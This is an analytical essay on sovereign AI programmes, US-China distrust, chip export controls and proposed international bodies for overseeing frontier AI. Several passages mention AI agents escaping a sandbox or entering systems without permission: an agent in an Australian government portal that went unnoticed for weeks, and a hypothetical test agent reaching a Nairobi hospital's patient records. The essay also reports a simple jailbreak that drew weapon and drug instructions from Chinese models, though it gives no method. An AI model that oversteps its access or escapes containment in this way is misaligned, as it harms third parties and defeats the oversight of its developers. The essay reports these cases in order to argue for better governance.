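Smaller countries are trying to share the cost. Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026 (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). Five days later, Norway agreed to explore joining. The Norwegian government's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* also mentions shared computing power and frontier models with safety as a "foundational design principle", but commits the ministers only to exploring these ideas. Canada and Finland signed a similar statement in April.

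In October, Canada announced an investment of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto developer that is merging with Germany's Aleph Alpha. Mark Carney, the prime minister, said Canada would not let the future of AI be decided "by those we don't know or by whom we don't trust", as quoted in Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*. The American chip company Nvidia is one of the private investors alongside the government.

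### What each layer gives control over

An AI service depends on several layers of technology, and a country that controls one can still be exposed at the others.

| Layer | What a country gains by controlling it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nobody abroad can stop it from expanding or replacing its computers | Almost no country can make advanced AI chips, and chips alone do not provide a model |
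| Cloud and data centres | It decides who may use the computers and what runs on them | A foreign government can block new chips, or give orders to a foreign operator |
| Models | Nobody can withdraw or secretly alter the copy it holds | The model ages, and a foreign base model may have flaws that its developer did not disclose |
| Data | It can keep records confidential and train models on local languages | Data are of little use without a model and computers to run it |

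Cohere says it cannot see the data that pass through its customers' models or shut the models off, because they run on the customers' own machines. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said the company has "no external dependencies other than chips", according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI champion Cohere is standing up the load-bearing walls* (2026). Chips are a large exception, but no developer outside the United States and China can offer much more independence.

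Most governments have started with computing infrastructure, which made up 80% of new projects in the first half of 2026. Nvidia supplies chips for 45% of all the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks. Some governments also hire an American company to run the computers. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion "sovereign AI cloud" uses Oracle's cloud platform and more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. Keeping the machines in Abu Dhabi may satisfy rules on where data must stay, but the US government could still give Oracle orders.

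### Does the spending deepen dependence?

CNAS argues that national data centres shift dependence on American technology to another layer rather than ending it. Frederike Kaltheuner and Leevi Saari go further in a series published with the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies. They think Europe's efforts to become independent could make it more dependent.

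*Europe's AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026) is mainly concerned with European support for companies that build applications on other people's models. Such a company pays a model developer and a cloud provider each time a customer uses its product. As it grows, it pays more to American suppliers, who can raise prices or change how the model behaves without notice.

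The supplier can also become a competitor. In April 2026, images posted on X appeared to show Anthropic testing an app builder much like Lovable's. Weeks later, Anthropic launched a legal product that competes with several start-ups that use its models. Kaltheuner and Saari compare such start-ups to an outsourced research department, because they take the risk of finding out what sells and their supplier then copies the result or buys the company. The Commission counts more than 4,100 AI start-ups with headquarters in the EU, worth €161 billion in total, but these figures don't show where the companies' revenue ends up.

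They consider open-weight models the most serious objection, because a start-up that could run an equally good model itself would no longer need Anthropic or Google. They reply that only a few companies release the largest open-weight models, often under restrictive licences, and that the same cloud providers own most of the computers needed to run them. The argument about computers is strong, but the one about licences is weaker, since a company that already has a model can usually keep using it even if the developer releases no more.

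The argument is persuasive about subsidies for companies like Lovable. It applies less well to a public data centre or a model trained from scratch, and Kaltheuner and Saari do not measure whether Europe's policies have increased its dependence. The figures from CNAS are mixed. American companies take part in about half of the infrastructure and model projects, but the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August 2026. Some of those projects may have foreign suppliers that they do not disclose.

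Defenders of sovereign AI mostly reply that complete independence was never the goal. Tarkowski and Sieker share the worry that Europe could spend billions and end up more dependent, but they define sovereignty as the ability to keep critical services running under stress. That could mean European companies running the computers for hospitals and defence inside the EU, even if the chips are foreign. Bernhard Rohleder of Bitkom, the German digital industry association, wants a country to have substantial abilities of its own and be free to choose where it buys the rest, according to Kaufmann's *Europe races to close AI gap with the US* (2026). The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* calls full self-sufficiency too expensive, too slow and, for most countries, impossible.

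Partial control helps most by giving governments time to adapt. Users lost access to Fable 5 within hours. By contrast, if Washington banned chip exports to Germany, the chips already in German data centres would keep working, and the country would fall behind over years. CNAS is right that a national data centre only shifts the dependence, but a government can prepare for a slow loss much more easily than for a sudden one. This benefit largely disappears if an American company runs the data centre or supplies the model as a remote service.

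American policy could also reduce the demand for alternatives. CNAS advises Washington to make access more predictable rather than try to get other countries to adopt the entire American stack, because even its closest allies will not accept that much dependence.

### Bargaining power, money and attention

Supporters of international oversight could welcome national AI programmes because a country that trains its own models learns how they work and has computers for testing other developers' models, which most regulators lack. Chavez expected sovereign AI to give more countries a seat in international negotiations as developers with a direct stake in the outcome. A government with a usable alternative can also threaten more credibly to exclude a company that refuses testing. Carney complained in June 2026 that Canada "lacks the leverage to push back" against foreign suppliers (quoted in Outlook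 India's *Mark Carney Warns Foreign AI Dependence Puts Canada's Sovereignty At Risk*).

Canada is pursuing both policies at once, so national spending does not have to crowd out safety work. It joined the EU's supercomputing network at the October summit where it announced the Cohere investment. Its government has floated an international "technology stability board" to regulate AI models, according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*. Canada and Germany have also promised up to C$300 million for LawZero, a Montreal non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio to develop safer kinds of AI, according to Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From All In 2026* (2026).

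Spending is still lopsided. Canada's share of the LawZero funding is at most C$150 million, less than a tenth of what it may invest in Cohere. Ministers and skilled staff are also scarce, especially in small countries, and governments can show voters a new data centre more easily than a testing agreement.

Owning part of a developer also changes what a government wants from AI rules. France and Germany had already sided with their own developers in negotiations over the AI Act. Cohere came last of the 12 companies whose safety frameworks Stelling and colleagues graded in 2025. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, has since proposed that developers should have to prove a model safe before they deploy it, a stricter position than that grade suggests. But a Canadian regulator that blocked a Cohere release would now reduce the value of a public investment.

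More developers would also mean more companies for an international body to inspect. This is a small problem now, because most national models are too weak to fall under rules for frontier AI. The problem would grow if the gigafactories or a Canadian-Norwegian frontier model succeeded, particularly if the developers published the weights, since nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it.

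A national model would have given a British hospital a fallback in June 2026, but it would not have kept OpenAI's agent out of the Australian Medicare portal. Governments that build their own AI therefore still need some influence over how American developers test theirs.

Governments have more direct influence over the companies they fund. Canada will pay Cohere in stages, so it could make independent testing before each release a condition of the next payment. Cohere has agreed to keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, but the other commitments the government announced mostly concern jobs, research partnerships, computing infrastructure and a headquarters in Canada.

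## 2022 to 2026: China's distrust, and American distrust of China

Britain and France lost access to Anthropic's newest models for 18 days in June 2026, whereas China has faced American restrictions on AI since 2022 and has little reason to expect them to end. American allies worry that Washington might cut them off or that a developer is hiding a problem. Many American officials openly say they want to slow China's AI industry, so Beijing suspects that American safety warnings serve the same purpose.

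### Chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The stated aim was to keep the chips out of Chinese weapons and surveillance systems. But training a frontier model takes thousands of such chips, so the controls also hold back Chinese companies that do no military work. Washington has since tightened and loosened the controls several times.

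By November 2026 the best chip China could buy was Nvidia's H200, which was no longer the company's most advanced. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump suggested the US might sell China the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist. Selling China each chip only once it is no longer the best looks designed to preserve an American lead, as Beijing claims. American officials could answer that military advantage also depends on having better equipment than the other side.

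Chinese companies also rent computers abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from overseas data centres and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department acted against chip renting by requiring exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt. The exemption gives those five countries a grievance too, since a Malaysian data centre operator may need a US licence for chips that an American competitor in the same city can import without one.

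China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new American export rule, which it said violated understandings between the two presidents. A week later, the ministry extended its suspension of China's own curbs on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for chips and military equipment, but kept the option of reinstating the curbs.

### Bans on Chinese users and accusations of copying

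OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict access to their models in China. OpenAI began blocking requests from Chinese software developers in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic barred majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world from using its models. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services. Europeans make much the same argument about American companies, citing Section 702 and the CLOUD Act.

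American developers also accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training copies of American models on those models' answers. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that the US government has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American systems.

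If Anthropic's figures are right, the three companies clearly broke its terms. But outsiders cannot check the figures, which also do not show how much of the Chinese models' ability came from Claude. American developers are also in an awkward position to complain, since they trained their own models on large amounts of other people's writing without asking. The ban and the copying probably make each other worse, because a Chinese company that cannot buy access openly has more reason to use false accounts, and each discovery of false accounts strengthens the case for a stricter ban.

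### "Fear marketing"

Chinese media have described American warnings about AI as "fear marketing" by companies that want to keep their lead, according to NDTV. Western critics make a similar charge of criti-hype, but in the Chinese version the supposed victim is China. After Dario Amodei's September essay on pacing AI development, China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China".

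The Global Times was right that Amodei called for the United States to slow China's progress and keep its restrictions on chip sales. But this doesn't show that he invented the danger, because someone who thinks AI is dangerous and distrusts the Chinese government would want both safety rules and chip controls.

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, made a better argument on 30 August. As Siegel (2026) summarises it in *US, China Psy-Op Accusations Signal Deep Distrust on AI Regulation*, American efforts to restrain dangerous capabilities elsewhere will not seem sincere while American companies escape real scrutiny at home. Before the September summit, the account added that substantive talks could begin only after Washington had shown that safety rules worked on its own companies. Anyone can check this complaint, and it holds up fairly well, because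 the accord that six American companies signed at the White House that month has no legal force.

Some Americans make the same accusation in reverse. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, took the absence of "doomer" groups in China as a sign that the American campaign for a pause was not genuine. Trump said that only China was happy about the opposition to AI and data centres. Siegel compares this to President Reagan's claim in 1982 that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the nuclear freeze movement. The House Intelligence Committee later found that Soviet agents had no significant influence on that movement. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment observes that each government tends to see a conspiracy on the other side, even when it knows that its own country's debate includes conflicting views.

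### What China does about the same risks

Chinese officials evidently regard the American warnings as more than advertising, even though state media have dismissed them. In September 2026 China updated its AI Safety Governance Framework, which now echoes Silicon Valley's fears about self-improving AI. Officials have also issued guidelines on rogue agents and drafted a cybercrime law that would require companies to stop people from using their models to write malicious code. Also in September, Chen Yixin, the head of China's main spy agency, warned that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models could threaten the country's critical infrastructure.

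Chinese scientists had already warned about AI's dangers in March 2024, when a group including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won computing's Turing Award, met Yoshua Bengio and other Western researchers in Beijing. Together they proposed "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Yao and his Chinese colleagues had nothing to gain from making American products sound powerful, so their signatures are good evidence against the "fear marketing" theory. The signatures also weaken Sacks's point that China lacks doomers, although China has no public campaign like the American one and gives independent campaigners little room to start one.

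It is less clear how much Chinese policy reduces these risks. Wong and Fedasiuk argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (2026) that regulators have treated model safety mainly as protecting the regime. For example, a safety benchmark from a government think tank includes a category for "sensitive politics", which covers territorial sovereignty and major national policies. A model could score well in that category and still explain how to make a weapon.

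In late 2025, the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to give instructions for producing fentanyl and anthrax, using a simple trick that OpenAI had blocked long before. The test was informal and the models are now old, but the result shows that close government supervision had not fixed a basic flaw.

The group also quotes an official commentary that said the framework's 2025 version would "gain international trust" and help Chinese AI expand abroad. Chinese safety policy can therefore also serve as marketing, though the risks it addresses are still real.

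### China's offer to other governments

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a meeting on the Belt and Road, China's international infrastructure programme. In the initiative, China calls for equal rights to develop AI and a greater voice for developing countries. China also condemns exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains, an obvious reference to chip controls. In 2024, China followed with a plan to help poorer countries build AI skills.

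In July 2025 China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), based in Shanghai, and launched it a year later with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. Russia is under American sanctions and shares China's objection to export controls. Poorer countries have more practical reasons to join. China offers them training and cheap open-weight models that they can run themselves, and most of them had no part in the G7's discussions of AI. Wong and Fedasiuk, who criticise the initiatives, think China's language about development and inclusiveness is winning it support in these countries. The emphasis on non-interference may also appeal to governments that don't want outsiders to judge how they use AI at home. Members need not side with China on everything. Kazakhstan, for example, joined both WAICO and the American-led Pax Silica within three weeks.

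Wong and Fedasiuk fear that Chinese standards will make Chinese models easier to export and American ones more expensive to sell. They advise Washington to take part in international rule-making, because staying away leaves the rules to Beijing. The China Media Project is more doubtful about WAICO itself. An opinion article in the journal *Nature* had urged other governments to join, arguing that China leads the world in AI regulation. The group replied that China wants AI mainly to raise its international standing, and that it will put national development ahead of safety when the two conflict. It cites open-weight models as an example. Scientists have warned that criminals could misuse these models, but China promotes them as national strategy, so it would struggle to restrict them.

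These criticisms are fair, but most also apply to the United States, which uses its AI exports to spread American standards and has opposed global rules. A ministry in a poor country may reasonably prefer a self-interested offer to no offer.

### Restricting China while asking for its help

Sacks objects to any agreement that would slow AI development. He says China has "already rejected" the idea and nobody could check whether China kept a promise. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News in September, contrasting AI with the nuclear agreements of the Cold War.

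The leading companies want both to restrict China and to cooperate with it. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe protecting the American lead as a national security imperative, and both call for work with China on safety. Amodei argues in his essay that chip controls should slow China down, but that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". The two aims are compatible in one respect, since American companies can risk slowing down only if nobody is about to overtake them, and a larger lead gives them more time to be careful.

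The plan is much less attractive to China, which would have to accept a lasting disadvantage and help enforce it. The Associated Press reports that Amodei himself thinks a joint limit on the pace of AI development would probably be very difficult. China has shown more interest in talking than in slowing down. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that the two countries "should go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation is growing.

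### Why so much depends on verification

Verification means checking compliance by evidence instead of relying on trust. Suppose the Chinese and American governments both decided that limiting the largest training runs would make them safer. If one obeyed the limit while the other secretly broke it, the one that obeyed would fall behind and still face the danger. Neither would sign unless it could detect cheating early enough to respond. They lack the long record of cooperation that Britain and the United States could partly rely on.

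Cheating on an AI agreement is also easier to hide than cheating on a missile treaty. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but from above, a data centre training a frontier model looks much like one serving customers. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, would fit on a single hard drive. If the Institute for Progress was right about rented and smuggled chips, inspectors who visited only declared sites inside China in 2027 would have missed almost two-fifths of the country's advanced computing power.

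Chip controls appeal to Washington partly because they don't depend on China keeping a promise. But they also make inspections harder to negotiate. American officials could use a full list of China's chips and data centres to find gaps in their export controls, so Beijing has a reason to refuse inspection even if it intends to comply with an agreement.

Sacks is right that nobody can currently verify such an agreement, but the same is true of American promises. Beijing cannot see what OpenAI trains, and the White House keeps most of its testing of advanced models secret. Distrust does not rule out verification. Siegel points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate a class of missiles and inspect each other's facilities. She adds that the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is weak because private companies own most AI. An inspection agreement would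 therefore have to bind companies as well as governments.

### The Washington summit

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials saw a benefit even without trust, because Washington could learn about China's advances and weaknesses from the talks. Chinese officials could expect to learn about the United States in the same way, so both sides have a reason to attend and a reason to disclose little.

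The first session took place in the United States in September, as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led it. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that Xi's visit to Washington later that month ended without a formal agreement on AI. The visit did produce plans for a continuing dialogue and for a channel through which the two governments could contact each other about AI incidents.

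In separate statements on these plans, the two governments used different terms. China's foreign ministry called the talks the "China-US AI Dialogue". The White House used "super intelligence" and said the leaders had agreed on that wording, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The difference is probably symbolic, since "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. But it would matter if one side later argued that an incident involving an ordinary hacking agent did not count as a "super intelligence" incident.

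Neither side has publicly defined an incident or said who would answer the hotline. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, thinks a hotline could help if an AI agent got into sensitive infrastructure in one country and the other had to show that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. In the Australian Medicare breach, however, OpenAI took 54 days to notice that its agent had entered a government website, and Washington could not have warned anyone about an intrusion that the developer had not yet found.

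### Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said the next dialogue would cover methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule. Bessent then told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement to keep humans in control of military AI did not appear in any written statement after the talks. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's account contained no specific limits on military systems, and raises the question of whether a commander could approve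 a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more operations, but so far the only evidence for it is his own statement. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also rejected global regulation of AI at the summit.

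Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". China and the United States scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and their presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the US-China AI dialogue turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. China already requires official approval before release, and the leading American developers publish more about their safety tests than Chinese companies do. The two countries could compare these practices without revealing model weights or chip locations, though neither would learn whether the other was training something in secret.

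## The argument from distrust to international oversight, and the designs proposed since 2023

Talks between Washington and Beijing leave out most of the countries that American models can affect. Many researchers want those countries to have a say in overseeing frontier AI, and their argument often starts from distrust:

1. The most serious risks of frontier AI cross borders.
2. The people exposed to those risks cannot check the developer.
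3. The developer's home regulator is unwilling to control it, captured by it, or partial to its own country.
4. Other states cannot protect themselves alone.
5. Therefore, oversight of frontier AI should be international.

### How well the premises hold up

Recent incidents support the claim that harms from AI cross borders, at least for hacking. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) add in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that strict domestic rules do not protect a country from accidents and misuse that start elsewhere. Many other harms, such as those from a biased program that screens job applicants, are mostly local, and national law can deal with them. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, argues that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than an existential danger, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.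 Even if he is right, an engineering failure such as a badly built sandbox in California can harm a hospital abroad.

Apart from testers such as AISI and researchers who study open-weight models, most people exposed to these risks cannot check the developer. Victims who are not customers are the least able to do so. Services Australia had not bought the agent that entered its website, so it could not have tested the agent even as an ordinary user.

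The claim about the home regulator combines three charges, including that it is unwilling to regulate and that industry has captured it. Unwillingness is the easiest to fix, since one act of Congress could do it. In October 2026, President Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. It is harder to prove that industry has captured the regulator than that it has lobbied it.

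Partiality is the strongest charge because it does not depend on anyone behaving badly. American officials answer to American voters, and will probably worry more about a hospital in Ohio than one in Nairobi. Some foreign experts suspect worse than partiality, and BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that experts and policymakers privately fear that the United States is not a "good-faith actor" on AI safety.

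Other states can partly protect themselves on their own. A government can repair its own software, require hospitals to keep backups and ban a product from its market. But no country can prevent a dangerous test on another continent by itself, and a threat to ban a product puts much more pressure on a developer when it comes from the EU than from Kenya. These limits are a reason to cooperate, though a group of willing states might be enough.

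### The missing premise

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. An international body would also have to be more trustworthy than the American government, which distrust of that government does not establish, and it would have to get access to the models.

International inspection does have one advantage over self-inspection, which is credibility. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) cites a comparison that Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), made between his agency's work and lift inspections. Blix said that a sign stating that the building's owner had inspected the lift would be less credible than one naming an outside inspector. But outside inspectors are credible only if nobody with a stake in the result controls them.

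WAICO, which China initiated, is also an international body. The Tehran Times article *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that an Iranian official at WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, called for affordable access to AI and criticised "unilateral coercive measures". These are legitimate concerns for WAICO's members, but an American company would hardly trust such a body with its model weights.

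Britain's experience shows how easily a testing body can lose access to new models. In October the Telegraph reported that Washington had asked American developers not to give AISI their new models before release. The request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. That would explain the decision, for which Anthropic had given no public reason. Washington relented after a British minister lobbied it. If the report is right, a request was enough to shut out one of the best testing bodies in the world, run by a close ally. An international agency with Chinese or Russian members would have much more trouble getting access.

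### What an international body could do

Ho and colleagues list eight functions that an international body might perform. Four concern research and technology:

- supporting safety research;
- building agreement on risks and opportunities;
- developing frontier models;
- giving more people access to them.

The others concern rules:

- setting standards;
- helping countries apply them;
- monitoring compliance;
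- controlling inputs such as chips.

Five of the paper's eleven authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, one of them as a contractor. This is relevant for readers who worry about industry capture, although the paper openly discusses the weaknesses of every institution it describes.

The designs differ most in who finds out about a danger and who can act on it. Suppose a developer in California is testing an agent that can find and exploit flaws in hospital software. A hospital in Nairobi uses that software but has never bought the agent. During the test, the agent escapes its sandbox and gets into the hospital's patient records, where it could lock the staff out.

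Under the 2026 arrangements, the developer would learn of this first, perhaps weeks later. The hospital would probably find out only if the developer told it. The developer could stop the test, and the US government could press it to do so, but Kenya could do neither.

### An inspectorate like the IAEA

In 2023, Sam Altman and two other founders of OpenAI called for an AI body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has also called for one. The IAEA checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. A government declares its material and facilities, and inspectors use seals, cameras and samples to check the declaration. If their findings do not match it, the agency's board can refer the country to the UN Security Council.

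An AI inspectorate would probably begin with chips. Governments would declare their large data centres, and inspectors would count the chips in them and check the records of large training runs. They might also test finished models.

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, object that nuclear weapons can be monitored because they need scarce and bulky components, whereas checking an AI agreement would require deep access to models, data and code, which they doubt anyone would grant. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru that he also considers an IAEA for AI unlikely, because the spread of the technology is hard to control.

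McBride and Thierer underrate the nuclear comparison as it applies to training, since advanced chips are also scarce and large data centres are hard to hide completely. The comparison fails after training because a model's weights, unlike plutonium, can be copied, and a stolen copy works as well as the original.

The politics of inspecting AI also differ from those of nuclear inspection. Trager and colleagues point out that all the nuclear powers want to stop other countries from getting the bomb, so they have a common interest in inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material, but exempts the five recognised nuclear powers. An AI inspectorate would instead have to focus on the United States and China, because they have most of what is worth inspecting.

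In the Nairobi case, inspectors might know which data centre trained the model and how large the training run was. They would discover the model's hacking ability only if they were allowed to test it, and they would learn of the escape only if the developer reported it or gave them the agent's logs. The agency could then warn Kenya. If it followed the IAEA's procedure, it could not stop the test on its own and would have to go to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

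### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues, two of whom worked for Microsoft, would keep international inspectors out of most laboratories. They propose an International AI Organization that certifies countries. It would work as follows:

1. Governments agree on minimum safety standards.
2. Each country's own regulator licenses developers, large data centres and the most advanced models. One suggested threshold is 10²⁴ operations, meaning the individual calculations that computers perform in training a model.
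3. The organisation checks whether the regulator is doing its job and certifies the country if it is.
4. Certified countries refuse products whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to sell them chips.

The design draws on the international bodies for aviation and shipping and on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. Countries often sign agreements and then avoid the burden of punishing violators. To address this, the proposal would require a country to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Punishment would then be automatic unless a government acted to prevent it.

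Poorer countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies on their territory. For American models, a country such as Kenya would still rely on an American regulator, but outsiders would have examined that regulator, which nobody abroad can do now.

The threat of exclusion works best on small countries. The FATF put Kenya on its "grey list" in 2024. It has never listed the United States, although it found in 2016 that American law fell short of its standard on disclosing who really owns companies. Refusing every product made with American AI would be far more disruptive, since programmers almost everywhere use it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a major market left, others might follow and the strict version of the agreement could collapse.

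This design offers the earliest warning of the danger to the Nairobi hospital, because the developer would have to submit its plans to the American regulator before training the model, and the regulator could refuse a licence. Kenya would learn of the danger only if the regulator or the organisation passed on the warning. If the regulator ignored the danger, the United States might eventually lose its certificate, but probably only after repeated failures and too late to protect this hospital.

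### One laboratory for everyone

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes banning all training runs above 10²⁴ operations except in one international laboratory. It argues that testing a finished model is too late because the model may become dangerous during training. Member governments would require cloud companies to block larger runs and would check that other members were doing the same.

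The laboratory would have no internet connection and would be in a neutral place such as Singapore. Its researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, try to prove them safe, and only then build stronger ones. Members would share the benefits, starting with results such as new medicines. Any country could join, but only selected scientists would do the most sensitive work, and anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison.

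This would remove the commercial race and end Washington's sole control over the best models. It would also create one institution whose staff knew far more than anyone else and could not legally talk about it. Foreign governments would have to trust the laboratory's managers instead of OpenAI, on even less public evidence. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that centralisation could slow safety research and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. They do not address whether such a ban is politically possible.

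The limit would also have to fall over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance drops about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train in 2023 could be matched for $1 million in 2027. A fixed limit would stop fewer dangerous models each year, but lowering it would require governments to police more and more computers.

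Under this plan, the Californian test would be illegal if the model exceeded the limit, and the cloud company should have blocked its training. Any equally capable model would be in the international laboratory, whose managers would learn of the danger first and could stop the work. The hospital might never hear about the danger, but the model would have no internet connection and could not easily reach Nairobi.

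### Scientific panels

A scientific panel would give governments an agreed account of the evidence and leave decisions to them. Ho and colleagues take the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as one model. For one of its recent assessments, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers. There is much less research on the risks of advanced AI, and it goes out of date faster. If governments chose the experts or approved the text line by line, the panel's reports would carry more political weight but could also take longer and be vaguer.

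The UN now has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which called the Hugging Face attack "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing control of AI, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Statements like this are useful because, as Chatham House argues, governments cannot enforce an agreement if they keep disagreeing about the facts. But a panel could not stop a test. It would probably describe the Nairobi incident months afterwards, and only if someone had disclosed it.

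### A network of AI security institutes

In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) consider a single global authority premature. They would instead expand the existing mix of national institutes, standards bodies and international forums. They argue that AI changes quickly, and that several bodies working in parallel can try different approaches, while the others can continue if one fails. They note that the internet also works without a central governing body, but acknowledge that engineers had to add much of its security later.

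The AI security institutes are the part of this mixture that can test models. Kenya was a founding member of their international network in November 2024. That year, the American and British institutes published a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model, which is cited in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals.

However, having many institutes provides less protection if they all depend on the same few companies and the same government for access, because one request from Washington could affect every foreign institute at once.

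British testers might discover the agent's hacking ability before release and tell their Kenyan colleagues. In the Nairobi case, though, the agent escapes during the developer's own testing, possibly before any institute has seen it. The institutes could publish a warning, but they have no power to stop the work.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Recent proposals would either stop the most advanced AI or require its developers to provide more proof, carry more insurance and report more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) takes the first approach, with a draft treaty that relies on verification instead of trust.

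In its *Summary*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, proposes a treaty that would require monitoring of training runs above 10²² operations and ban those above 10²⁴. The treaty would cover any cluster as powerful as 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which even a small company could own.

This draft has some of the strictest checks of any proposal, but it would initially give most of the world no vote. The United States and China would run the executive council and decide unanimously, including on surprise inspections, so either could presumably block an inspection. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

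*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* instead proposes that middle powers form a coalition to deter anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. This gives the exposed countries a role, though they have much less leverage over the superpowers than the superpowers have over them.

Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, asked on 23 September 2026 for four main requirements:

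- **Proof of safety:** developers must show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy.
- **Licences:** governments should license frontier AI as they license medicines, aviation and nuclear energy.
- **Insurance:** developers should carry liability insurance.
- **Incident reports:** countries should agree on what counts as an AI incident and share a way of reporting it.

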